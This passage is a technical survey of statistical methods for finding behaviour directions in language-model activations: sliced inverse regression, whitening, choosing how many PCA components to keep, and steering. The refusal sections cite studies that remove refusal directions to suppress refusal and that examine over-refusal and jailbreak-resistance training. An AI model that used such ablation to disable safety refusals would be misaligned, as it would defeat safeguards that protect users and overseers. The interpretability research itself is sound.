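*On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2015) proves that SIR converges to the right subspace if d/n, the ratio of dimensions to examples, tends to zero. For one true direction and normal activations with identity covariance, it also proves that SIR doesn't converge if d/n tends to a positive number. In simulations with 200 examples, ten slices and a score equal to one coordinate plus noise of the same variance, the angle between the estimated and true directions rises steadily with d/n. The cosine formula gives an angle of about 25 degrees when d is a tenth of n and at least 55 degrees when d equals n.

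A second paper gives the rate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the optimality of sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, measure error as the squared distance between the projection matrices onto the true and estimated subspaces. With K true directions and identity covariance, the error of SIR is at most of order

K(d − K)/(nλ)

where λ is now the smallest of the K genuine eigenvalues. For one direction with λ = 0.5 and 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 41. The error can't exceed 2 for one direction, so the bound promises nothing at this sample size.

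If only s of the d coordinates matter, the best achievable error is of order

(Ks + s·log(ed/s))/(nλ)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. One practical method, DT-SIR, ranks the coordinates by how much their averages vary between slices, keeps the highest-ranked ones and runs SIR on those. It reaches this rate for one direction when s is small enough relative to d. Even if only ten coordinates mattered, the formula would give 0.8 with 200 examples and 0.03 with 5,000, ignoring an unknown constant. There is also little reason to expect a behavior direction to use only a few coordinates. Where a model has a few coordinates with enormous variance, ranking unscaled coordinates could simply select those.

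Estimating many directions is harder than estimating a few. *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (2023) finds that the smallest eigenvalue belonging to a true direction, λ, tends to fall exponentially as the number of true directions, K, grows. It also proves that, without further assumptions, every method has a worst-case error of at least order Kd/(nλ), where d is the activation dimension and n is the number of samples. The last directions of a large behavior subspace may therefore need far more data than the first.

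As with LDA, running PCA first can make the inversion possible. In *Inference of an explanatory variable from observations in a high-dimensional space*, Watson, Trouilhet and colleagues (2017) used this approach on simulated spectral lines whose covariance matrix had a condition number of about 300,000. They kept six principal components, ran SIR on them and predicted the width of each line from similar examples. With one direction, the average error was 0.223 for SIR and 0.616 for PCA. With the best number of directions for each method, it was 0.027 for SIR and 0.029 for PCA. SIR's advantage for this quantity came mostly from putting the useful variation first, so it nearly vanished once PCA could keep all six components.

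*Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (Tian, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the linearity condition nor the matrix inversion. The method multiplies each example's scores by the negative gradient of the log density at that example, averages the products and takes the leading singular vectors. It needs several different scores per example to find several directions. The density can be estimated from unlabeled examples, which are easy to collect for language models. But for normally distributed activations, the gradient term is Σ⁻¹(h − μ), so the method still has to estimate the information that SIR gets from the inverse covariance. Tian recommends the method for moderate dimensions, so using it on activations with 4,096 coordinates would probably require reducing their dimension first.

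### Whitened and unwhitened class means

Without the whitening step, sliced inverse regression becomes a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the class means, which requires no matrix inverse. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a similar method, the SVD of the covariance between activations and targets, to find a subspace in Llama 3 8B. If the targets are category labels, this subspace is the span of the centered class means.

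The best evidence about whitening comes from *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* by Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026). They compared estimators on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and on HuBERT, a speech model. The concepts included 40 speakers and 28 professions in short biographies. They estimated each subspace on one set of data, trained linear classifiers on a second and tested them on a third. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent with only the subspace or only what remained after removing it.

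| Subspace | Professions, inside | Professions, after removal | Speakers, inside | Speakers, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class LDA (whitened) | 76.0 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Class means (unwhitened) | 72.2 | 29.8 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Always guessing the largest class | 30.0 | 30.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

LEACE measures a concept with the whitened directions but subtracts it along the class means, so it matches LDA inside the subspace and matches the unwhitened means after removal.

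Whitening also helped keep other concepts out of the profession subspace. Classifiers predicting gender had an error of 0.8 percent on the unwhitened subspace and 26.6 percent on the whitened one. Professions differ in their share of women, so gender contributes to the differences between their means. Whitening reduces its weight because gender also varies within each profession. These experiments had plenty of data, including five hours of speech for a model with 768 dimensions, so they provide little evidence about whitening with a few hundred examples.

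The speaker results were poor because the second and third sets contained different people from the first. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional LEACE subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40, accuracy within the subspace rose from 48.9 to 60.9 percent, and accuracy after removing it fell from 54.4 to 39.7 percent. A subspace estimated from six harm categories may likewise miss a seventh, however many examples each category has.

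### Eleven languages as slices

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tests unwhitened class means on four larger language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems in eleven languages. The first estimator averages the activations for each language and takes an SVD of the eleven means, so it gives at most ten directions. The second subtracts from each activation the problem's average over its translations, scales the results to equal length and runs PCA on them, which can give more than ten directions.

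They measured how much of the squared length of the difference between two translations of a problem lay in each ten-dimensional subspace. On a separate set of grade-school problems, at the layer where the language means did worst, the language means captured 24.0 to 44.8 percent and within-problem PCA captured 29.6 to 46.2 percent. PCA on all activations, which used no language labels, captured more than the language means on two of the models (26.5 versus 24.0 percent on one, and 34.6 versus 32.8 percent on the other).

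These figures are somewhat biased against the class means, because they come from the layer where the class means do worst and because within-problem PCA maximizes something very close to the quantity measured. Ordinary PCA's strong result is still a good reason to include it as a baseline, since a subspace can capture much of a concept's variation just by containing the directions of largest overall variation.

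The removal results also depend on the choice of data. After either ten-dimensional subspace was removed, newly trained linear classifiers still identified the language of the grade-school problems with at least 99.7 percent accuracy. Removing all ten class-mean directions equalizes the language means on the competition problems, so no linear classifier could then achieve a lower average loss on those problems than a constant prediction. Language must therefore shift the grade-school activations in additional directions. Training the classifiers on the competition problems would show how much of the failure to remove language information comes from changing datasets.

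Punglia and colleagues also edited one model's activations in 37 ways while it solved the grade-school problems. Without edits, 62.6 percent of answers were both correct and in the right language. The best edit reached 64.2 percent. It weakened the activations' component along the first class-mean direction in the middle layers and amplified it in the later ones. Versions that used covariance estimates, including one modeled on LEACE, did no better. A ten-dimensional edit raised the share of correct answers from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but the model often switched languages, and only 53.8 percent of answers were both correct and in the right language. The researchers selected and evaluated the best edit on the same 250 problems, so its small gain needs confirmation.

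### A fair test of SIR

No one seems to have published a test of SIR with graded behavior scores on a generative language model's activations. The experiments on professions, speakers and languages all use unordered categories, so they don't show whether grading refusal or sycophancy improves a direction.

A fair test would need far more examples than dimensions for at least part of the comparison. A single attention head with 128 outputs is a convenient place to start. With 2,000 graded replies, the average noise eigenvalue would be 0.06, while a full layer with 4,096 dimensions would need about 64,000 replies to reach the same level. Repeating the test with 200 replies would show how quickly SIR deteriorates with fewer examples.

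The most important baseline for sliced inverse regression is the covariance between activations and the score, because it uses the same grades without slicing or whitening. Ridge regression on the score, unwhitened slice means, and the difference in mean activation between the top and bottom thirds by score would separate the effects of whitening, slicing and grading. Each method should use the same number of directions, and its penalty should be tuned with the same effort. The test replies should come from new topics and wordings, and their lengths should not correlate with the scores, since refusals are often shorter than answers.

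Such a test should also include a behavior whose path bends, such as hedging that differs in kind from refusal, because SIR can at best match the simpler covariance when the path is straight.

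## How many components to keep

PCA on paired differences can return as many components as there are pairs. Some can be large only because of sampling noise, so counting the large ones, as researchers sometimes do, can overstate how many dimensions a behavior has. A behavior with one true direction can appear to have several, and intervening on the extra ones can damage the model's output without affecting the behavior.

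### The spectrum of noise

With unlimited pairs, uncentered PCA on the running example would give one eigenvalue of 26, along δ, and 4,095 eigenvalues of 1. With 200 pairs, the differences span at most 200 dimensions, so the total noise variance of 4,096 is spread over 200 nonzero eigenvalues. The average noise eigenvalue is therefore about 20.5, which is the dimension ratio γ.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Baron derives, gives their range. When n and d are large and every coordinate has noise variance 1, the nonzero noise eigenvalues fill the interval from

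(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)²

A true direction with signal strength ℓ above √γ adds a separate eigenvalue of

(1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ)

In the running example, the noise eigenvalues range from 12.4 to 30.5, and the behavior's eigenvalue is 47.3. The second component is pure noise, even though its eigenvalue is close to 30.5, about 30 times the true noise variance in any direction.

On new pairs, the mean square of the differences along the second component is 1, not 30.5. Along the first component it is about 14, well below 47.3 but still far above the noise.

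### Explained variance and elbow plots

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 80 percent of the variance. The table applies this rule to the running example with different numbers of pairs.

| Pairs | Nonzero noise eigenvalues | Behavior's eigenvalue | Components for 80% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.4 to 30.5 | 47.3 | about 145 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 to 9.1 | 30.3 | about 610 |
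| 24,000 | 0.3 to 2.0 | 26.2 | about 2,650 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 26 | 3,272 |

Every row has one true direction. The rule gets worse with more data because it measures how widely the total variance is spread, and nearly all of that variance is noise.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses the 80 percent rule to study over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Over-refusals needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful requests, and the paper infers that a small set of directions may not capture them. But the first component explained more of the variance for harmful requests than for over-refusals, which could produce the difference by itself. If the first component in the running example explained half the total variance and the other components were still equal noise, reaching 80 percent would take about 100 components instead of 145. A more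 varied set of harmless requests would also need more components, whether or not the model refused them in more ways.

An elbow plot, or scree plot, shows the eigenvalues in order, and the investigator keeps the components before the curve flattens. This works in the running example because the behavior's eigenvalue, 47.3, is well above the noise at 30.5. But with a signal strength of 6, the behavior's eigenvalue would be 30.9, too close to the noise to stand out on the plot. The first component would still have a cosine of 0.31 with δ.

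Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, give an example with 15 true directions in which the plot has no clear elbow. The example has 100 data points in 1,000 dimensions, and most behavior datasets have a higher ratio of dimensions to data points. The paper's two alternatives to the plot, which measure distances between subspaces, gave 12 and 14 components.

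### Unequal noise

When noise variance differs by direction, the noise eigenvalues spread over a wider range. In the earlier version of the running example where 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.05, the noise eigenvalues for 200 pairs extend to 3.9. They would extend only to 2.2 if the same total noise were spread equally across all directions. About 35 pure-noise components exceed 2.2.

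Landa, Strino and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles*, show that counting the eigenvalues above the main range of the noise can be misleading when the noise is uneven. They simulated a 1,000 × 2,000 matrix with 20 true components, half of them weak, and made some rows, columns and blocks much noisier than others. Thirty-one eigenvalues lay above the main range of the noise. None of them came from the ten weak components, so about two thirds of the 31 came from noise.

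To correct this, they rescale rows and columns until the average noise variance is the same in every row and column. Exactly 20 eigenvalues then exceeded the Marchenko–Pastur limit. For activations, rescaling would correct for unusually noisy examples and coordinates, but not for variation that many coordinates share. Landa and colleagues find that the noise fits the Marchenko–Pastur law less well when its entries depend strongly on one another, as the coordinates of an activation usually do.

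Unequal noise also pulls the spurious components toward the noisier directions. In the example with 100 noisy directions, random matrix theory predicts that about 73 percent of the top noise component's squared length lies in those directions, compared with 2.4 percent for a random direction.

This matters most for removal. If ordinary activations vary in the same pattern as the differences, projecting out the top noise component removes about ten times as much variance as projecting out a random direction. Fluent text presumably depends on much of that variation, so removing several components unrelated to the behavior could make the model's output incoherent.

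### Subspaces and individual axes

When there are several true directions, PCA can find the subspace they span without finding the individual directions. Suppose the paired differences vary independently along two perpendicular directions with strengths 25 and 24, perhaps for two styles of refusal. With 200 pairs, the plane of the first two components contains slightly more than half of each true direction's squared length. But the axes within that plane are hard to distinguish because the strengths are so close, and the first component could be almost any mixture of the two styles.

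The standard tool for this problem is the Davis–Kahan theorem. In its simplest form, it bounds the sine of the angle between a true and an estimated subspace by

size of the error in the matrix / eigenvalue gap

where the gap separates the eigenvalues of the wanted subspace from all the others. For the first axis alone, the gap in this example is 1. For the plane, it is 24.

With few pairs, the bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. In the original running example, the gap is 25 but the error in the matrix is at least 29.5, because a noise eigenvalue has risen from 1 to 30.5. The bound on the sine is therefore above 1, so it gives no information, even though the first component has a cosine of 0.73 with δ.

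Haas, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *SuperPCA*, prove a result that is more useful when several signals have similar strengths. They ask how well the first r sample components together contain the strongest true direction u₁. In their bound,

sin θ ≤ √( (s₁ − q) / (s₁ − sᵣ₊₁) )

s₁ and sᵣ₊₁ are sample eigenvalues, and q is the mean square of the data along u₁. Adding components doesn't change the numerator, but it replaces the gap between the first and second eigenvalues with a larger one. With true strengths of 75, 70 and 25, the corresponding population gap grows from 5 to 50 when r goes from 1 to 2, which makes the bound about three times smaller.

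Their simulations show the same effect. They fixed the first and third strengths at 75 and 25 and raised the second from 25 to 75. As the second approached the first, the first sample component moved rapidly away from u₁, but the plane spanned by the first two sample components stayed close to u₁. So the leading subspace can be informative even when its individual axes are not.

If two retained components have similar eigenvalues, both could rotate in another sample. An investigator should therefore compare subspaces across datasets, not first component with first and second with second. Giving each axis its own meaning, such as "harm" and "politeness", is risky for the same reason.

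### When extra components are harmless

The argument from *SuperPCA* favors keeping a few more components than necessary. Liao, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Fixed-order PCA*, proving that extra components are harmless in large samples when the purpose is to estimate a treatment's effect by regression and hidden factors influence both treatment and outcome. PCA recovers these factors from a large set of other variables, and the regression uses them as controls. Components beyond the true number are nearly perpendicular to the real factors, so including a fixed number of them uses up only a few degrees of freedom.

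In one simulation with three true factors, keeping too few components inflated the test statistic's standard deviation far more than keeping too many. The standard deviation should have been 1. With 400 observations, it was 8.62 for two components, 1.01 for three and 1.05 for thirty. With 100 observations, it was 1.28 for thirty components.

This applies when a later step decides how much each component counts. A regression that uses components as controls can give a useless one a coefficient near zero, and so can a classifier trained on projections onto a few components. Removal has no such step, so projecting out ten components deletes all ten, including those that are only noise. Steering along ten components at fixed strengths likewise adds all ten.

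The theorem also assumes that no noise direction has an unusually large variance. Liao and colleagues would count such a direction as another factor, which makes sense for a regression meant to absorb every shared influence. In a behavior dataset, however, a high-variance direction could be a topic direction that doesn't belong in the behavior subspace. The theorem further assumes that the factors become stronger as the sample grows. When Liao and colleagues weakened the factors in a simulation, the standard deviation reached 1.83 even with the correct number of components.

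### Random sign flips

Parallel analysis compares the real components with those of artificial data that contain no signal. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, create the artificial data by flipping signs. For paired differences, a version with a 5 percent error rate works as follows:

1. Put the differences in an n × d matrix, one pair per row, and compute its singular values. Their squares divided by n are the eigenvalues discussed above.
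2. Flip the sign of each entry independently with probability one half, and compute the largest singular value of the new matrix.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 19 such values.
4. Keep components in order for as long as their singular values exceed all 19. Stop at the first one that doesn't.

If the data are pure noise with independent, symmetric entries, this test keeps a component at most 5 percent of the time. Flipping signs leaves the size of every entry unchanged, so it preserves differences in noise level between entries but scrambles any pattern that runs across them. In the running example, the largest eigenvalue after flipping is about 31, so the test keeps the first component and rejects the second.

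Flipping whole pairs would not change the singular values, since uncentered PCA ignores the order within pairs.

The older form of parallel analysis shuffles each column of the matrix instead. This mixes noisy examples with less noisy ones, and in one simulation by Hong and colleagues it chose eleven components when there was only one. Shuffling also causes a problem when the paired differences are uncentered and every pair is in the same order. Column j keeps its mean δⱼ, so the shuffled data still contain the behavior's mean shift and the test has almost no power to detect it.

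Hong and colleagues also tested several methods on pure noise with 60 examples in 5,000 dimensions, which is close to the shape of behavior data. Sign flips found a component in 1 percent of runs, while three other methods found one in every run.

The test's main weakness for activations is that it assumes independent entries. Topic moves many coordinates together, and flipping scrambles that pattern just as it scrambles the behavior. The test therefore counts topic directions as real components, which they are, even though they don't represent the behavior. The test can also miss a signal concentrated in a single coordinate, because flipping barely affects it.

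An investigator with several wordings for each side of the contrast can build a better comparison by pairing wordings with the same task and label, such as two ordinary-use framings, and running PCA on the differences between their activations. The resulting eigenvalues measure how much variation comes from wording and noise when the behavior doesn't change. A behavior component should have a larger eigenvalue than any of these, with the same number of pairs in both analyses.

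### Principal angles between halves

A second test checks whether separate data give the same subspace.

1. Split the pairs into two halves, keeping related prompts together.
2. Compute the first k components in each half, and put them in the columns of matrices U and V.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the principal angles: the first is the best match between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the best match among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.
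4. Do the same with the same-label pairs, over several splits, and count how many cosines from the real data are clearly larger.

Rotating the axes within either subspace doesn't change the result, so the test works even when the individual components are unstable.

Cosines well below 1 can still be strong evidence of a shared direction. With 100 pairs in each half of the running example, the first components of the two halves have a cosine of only about 0.35. This is strong evidence because the best match between two random five-dimensional subspaces of this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

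After splitting, a component has to be stronger to appear in both halves than it would to appear in the full dataset, because each half has a higher dimension ratio. In the running example, the detection threshold rises from 4.5 to 6.4. Chandak and Yun analyze this effect and prove that equal halves are the best choice.

They also propose choosing k by minimizing a distance between the subspaces. The squared chordal distance is

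k + m − 2 × (sum of the squared cosines)

where m is the dimension of the reference subspace from the other half. Adding a component raises the first term by 1, so it lowers the distance only if more than half of its squared length lies in the reference subspace. Without adjustment, this rule would keep nothing in the running example, where the shared component has only about 13 percent of its squared length there. Chandak and Yun's proof that the method finds the right number of dimensions includes a regularization term. For weak signals, it is safer to compare the cosines with those from same-label pairs.

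Agreement between halves rules out sampling noise, but a topic that occurs in both halves will also agree.

### Gains over random added directions

The last test asks whether an added component changes the behavior more than an arbitrary direction would.

1. Measure the behavior and the fluency of the output on held-out prompts, using the first k components.
2. Add component k + 1 and measure both again. Hold the total size of the intervention fixed, so that a stronger push can't pass for a better direction.
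3. Replace component k + 1 with each of 19 random directions in turn, made perpendicular to the first k.
4. Keep the component only if it improves the behavior score more than all 19 random directions do, without a larger loss of fluency.

The random directions should vary as much as real activations do. Summing centered activations from unrelated prompts, each multiplied by a random normal number, produces such directions. Directions drawn equally from all 4,096 dimensions would mostly avoid the high-variance ones, so their effect on fluency would look too small.

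### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves as more directions are used, up to t, and then levels off. This must hold both when adding the directions to induce the behavior and when removing them to suppress it.

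They studied two kinds of refusal with 200 contrasts each. For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. For general refusal, they contrasted answers that refused harmless questions with answers that helped. They built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in three ways: centered PCA, SVD without centering, and the cluster centers from k-means. With one cluster, k-means gives the mean difference.

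One dimension was enough for safety refusal on both models, and extra dimensions made little difference. For general refusal, even five dimensions failed. On Llama, adding the directions stopped improving results after about three dimensions with k-means, and removing them did not work in any of the four test settings. On Qwen, removing them changed refusals but made the answers less coherent at three and five dimensions. Qwen's answers lost coherence in the same way with the safety subspaces.

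The result for safety refusal is convincing because it directly tests whether one direction controls the behavior. The result for general refusal is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but the five directions may have been the wrong ones. They recorded these activations at the end of the answer, when the model had already refused or helped, so the contrast may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. If components two to five mostly captured noise or wording, adding them wouldn't help, however many dimensions general refusal has.

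The loss of coherence also has more than one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subspaces overlap with general capabilities. Spurious components biased toward high-variance directions would produce the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Each test set had about 50 prompts, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences between dimensions could easily be due to chance.

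#### Did centering hurt PCA?

For safety refusal, k-means, uncentered SVD, and centered PCA all worked on Qwen, but centered PCA did not work on Llama. Centering is a likely reason, since it removes the mean difference that the other two methods keep. Without that difference, centered PCA depends on how much the shift varies from pair to pair, which may have been enough on Qwen but not on Llama.

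A wrong sign is a less likely explanation, because it would affect steering but not removal. Still, the study doesn't isolate the effect of centering. A simple test would be to reverse half of the Llama pairs at random before centering, which would restore most of the mean-shift term. If PCA then worked as well as SVD, centering would be the cause.

#### Different directions for different refusals

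*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are close to perpendicular. The paper concludes that the categories have distinct directions, though steering with these directions has similar effects.

Sampling error alone can produce cosines this low. In the running example, two mean differences from separate sets of 200 pairs have a cosine of about 0.55, although both estimate the same δ. Eleven estimates of one direction with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would also look high-dimensional under PCA. The first component would explain 55 percent of their squared length, and reaching 80 percent would take seven components.

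Estimating each category's direction twice, from separate data, helps show whether a low cosine between categories reflects a real difference or sampling error. Dividing the cosine between two categories by the geometric mean of their within-category cosines (the cosine between each category's two estimates) removes most of the effect of sampling error. If the cosine between categories is 0.5 and both within-category cosines are 0.55, the true directions have a cosine of about 0.91. If both within-category cosines are 0.9, which is closer to what Braun's datasets suggest for 225 pairs, the true cosine is about 0.56 and the categories really do differ. Even then, the difference may come from prompt topics. A shared refusal direction plus a separate topic direction for each category would explain both the low cosines and the similar effects of steering.

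#### Changes during safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training it to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones, subtracted the identity matrix and ran an SVD on the result. With supervised training, one component explained most of the change in the first ten layers, and the number of components needed to explain most of the change peaked around layer 20.

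This count depends on an explained-variance threshold, so it doesn't separate real components from noise. The map has 16.8 million coefficients, and errors in estimating them would add spurious components.

Two other results are better evidence. At each layer, the best of the first 100 components predicted refusals about as well as a trained direction that was nearly perpendicular to all of them. Choosing the best of 100 inflates accuracy, since the best of 100 random classifiers would typically score 59 percent on 200 balanced test prompts. But this can't explain the whole result, because components of the trained model's own activations predicted refusals poorly when selected the same way.

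Pan and colleagues also found a minor component that responded to the typical wording of one type of jailbreak. Removing it weakened refusals of that type of jailbreak but not of other types. They had predicted this effect from the wording, and a noise component would be unlikely to produce it. A comparison with random directions of similar variance would strengthen the evidence.

#### Directions trained on behavior

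In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) avoided PCA and its noise spectrum by using gradient descent to train directions based on how interventions changed refusals. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone is the set of all combinations of some basis directions with nonnegative weights. Directions sampled from the cones generally controlled refusal, though the weakest ones became much less effective as the cone's dimension grew.

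This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because one direction can be enough even if many others would also work. Wang and colleagues looked for the fewest directions that are enough, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for the largest set in which every direction works.

A five-dimensional cone doesn't require five mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along a single direction β. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of about 0.45 with β, and every nonnegative combination of them then has a cosine at least that large, so adding any of these combinations would increase refusal. If the refusal signal in the activations also lies along β, removing one of the five directions would remove a fifth of the signal, and removing several would remove more. The finding that removing several directions together had a larger effect than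 removing one is therefore compatible with a single direction.

A stricter test gives stronger evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if removing one doesn't change how strongly activations express the other at any layer. Perpendicular directions often failed this test because removing one weakened the other in later layers. When they added independence to the training objective, they still found several directions that changed refusals significantly more than random vectors did. If refusal depended on a single direction, removing one of these should have weakened the signals that later layers compute from it.

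Of these studies, this one best excludes sampling noise, because it tested the directions on a separate benchmark, where chance patterns in the training prompts wouldn't help. However, directions trained on the outcome should easily outperform random vectors, and each additional independent direction had a weaker effect. Training can also find directions that ordinary prompts never activate. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this for the first independent direction by showing that changing the prompt alone could weaken it in the activations.

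## Results on safety-relevant behaviors

In comparisons on real behaviors, the mean difference usually steers better than a single principal component. The gap varies widely, partly because studies use "PCA" for different calculations and apply their vectors at different strengths. For detection, the mean difference and logistic regression often perform almost equally well.

### Seven behaviors in one chat model

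Im and Li compared four estimators on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviors, they computed every vector from the same multiple-choice pairs, at the same layer. They used validation questions to choose one of six multipliers for each vector, then measured accuracy as the percentage of new questions on which the model preferred the intended answer. Their classifier was a logistic regression trained for 1,000 steps.

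| Behavior | Mean difference | Classifier | PCA on paired differences | PCA on all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 82 | 68 | 62 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision theory puzzle) | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 80 | 64 | 66 |
| Self-awareness as an AI | 80 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 44 | 58 | 58 |
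| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 54 | 56 | 56 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests 50 test questions per behavior. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the 6-point lead on wealth-seeking amounts to three questions. But the mean difference performed best on all seven behaviors, both when Im and Li steered toward the behavior and when they steered against it, which would rarely happen by chance.

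For refusal, the mean probability of the refusing answer was 87.5 percent with the mean difference added and 23.3 percent with it subtracted. With PCA on paired differences, it was 64.5 and 63.0 percent, so the vector had almost no effect either way. PCA may have done so badly because its vector pointed in the wrong direction or was too short. Length can't be the only reason, because a PCA vector of the same length moved the coordination answers by 22 points.

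The classifier's vector may also have been too short. Im and Li set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction, and found that it pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. The classifier's 8-point deficit on corrigibility is therefore weak evidence that its direction is worse.

The free-form results are less favorable to the mean difference. GPT-4 rated answers on a 10-point scale, and Im and Li measured the gap between adding and subtracting each vector. The mean difference had the largest gap for four behaviors and the classifier for the other three, including corrigibility (7.6 points compared with 2.3). For refusal, the mean difference had the largest gap, but it was only 0.4 points, because answers scored 10 with the vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted. Answers under the PCA vectors scored about 4.5 in both directions.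 If the PCA vectors left the model nearly unchanged, then adding and subtracting the mean difference both made the model refuse more, so the vector didn't control refusal.

Im and Li also examined questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer. Steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 44 points for corrigibility and 34 for refusal, while steering with the classifier raised it for every behavior. They explain that the mean difference moves negative examples to where positive ones are, but its objective does not account for the effect on examples that are already positive.

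The 44-point loss is hard to reconcile with the overall corrigibility score. The vector from PCA on all activations barely affected corrigibility. Accuracy was 62 percent when steering with it in either direction, so the unsteered model probably got about 62 percent of the questions right. A 44-point loss on the questions it got right would limit the overall mean probability to about 72 percent, but the reported value is 85.7 percent. The two results probably come from different steering strengths, so the harm to positive examples may be smaller at the strength that gave the best overall score.

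### Filtering the mean difference

Xenos and colleagues try to remove nuisance variation from the mean difference before steering. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, needs examples of several concepts, each of which forms a class:

1. Average the activations in each class, then average the class means to get a grand mean. Let δ_c be the mean of class c minus the grand mean.
2. Compute each class's scatter matrix around the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the covariance within the class.
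3. For the target class t, compute A = S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other classes), where r ≥ 0 sets how heavily to penalize nuisance variation.
4. Take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, and project δ_t onto the subspace they span. The result is the steering vector.

A direction has a large eigenvalue if the target's activations lie far from the grand mean along it and the other classes' activations don't. Like LDA, the method uses covariances to suppress nuisance directions, but it subtracts matrices instead of inverting one.

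The weight r matters a lot when the data are badly unbalanced. Suppose the behavior shifts the target's activations by 5 along one direction, and a topic shifts activations by 10 along a perpendicular one. The topic occurs in 90 percent of the target's examples and in 20 percent of the examples in each of many other classes. The target's mean is then about 5 units from the grand mean along the behavior and 7 along the topic, so δ_t has a cosine of only 0.58 with the behavior. With equal noise in all directions, which doesn't affect the eigenvectors, the part of A for these two directions has rows

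(25, 35) and (35, 58 − 16r)

where 58 and 16 are the mean squared distances from the grand mean along the topic, in the target and in the other classes. With r = 1, the projected vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the behavior, so the projection barely helps. With r = 10, the cosine is 0.97.

Xenos and colleagues planted such a confound in real data for ten text concepts. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic cluster. On the skewed data, the steering score of the unprojected vector δ_t fell 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the vector's cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.85. The projected vector's score fell 12 percent, to 0.543, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.07.

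The experiment is good evidence that the projection works without topic labels. If the labels are available, subtracting the known topic direction from δ_t is simpler and does slightly better, with a score of 0.583.

The main comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four benchmarks. The first three columns of the table show the average improvement over each unsteered model, in percent. The last column shows only Gemma's score for truthful and informative answers, which was 79.5 without steering.

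| Vector | Text concepts | Personality traits | Emotions | Truthful answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +143 | +18 | +236 | 84.8 |
| "RepE" | +119 | +11 | +229 | 79.9 |
| "PCA" | +193 | +20 | +249 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive covariance | +404 | +29 | +321 | 92.2 |

Contrastive covariance steering beat the other six steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In a blind study of 296 answers to the text-concept prompts, 23 human raters ranked it first among five conditions, as the automated judge did. A plain instruction in the prompt still worked better for text concepts, scoring 1.03 on Gemma compared with 0.84 for contrastive covariance steering.

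Tuning accounts for some of this lead. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept using the evaluation prompts, while the mean difference has only its strength to tune. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the method still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. On Gemma, fixing these values lowered its text-concept score from 0.84 to 0.70, still above the mean difference at 0.48. Its personality score fell from 82.4 to 76.5, slightly below the mean difference at 77.2.

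### Three calculations called PCA

PCA performs much worse than the mean difference in the first study but often outperforms it in the second, mostly because the two studies compute different things.

| Study and label | Data analyzed | Mean shift in the matrix | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, "RepE" | Paired differences | Only if they didn't center the differences | 1 |
| Xenos and colleagues, "RepE" | Positive activations minus the average negative activation | Yes | 1 |
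| Xenos and colleagues, "PCA" | Positive activations minus their own average | No | 1 to 32 |

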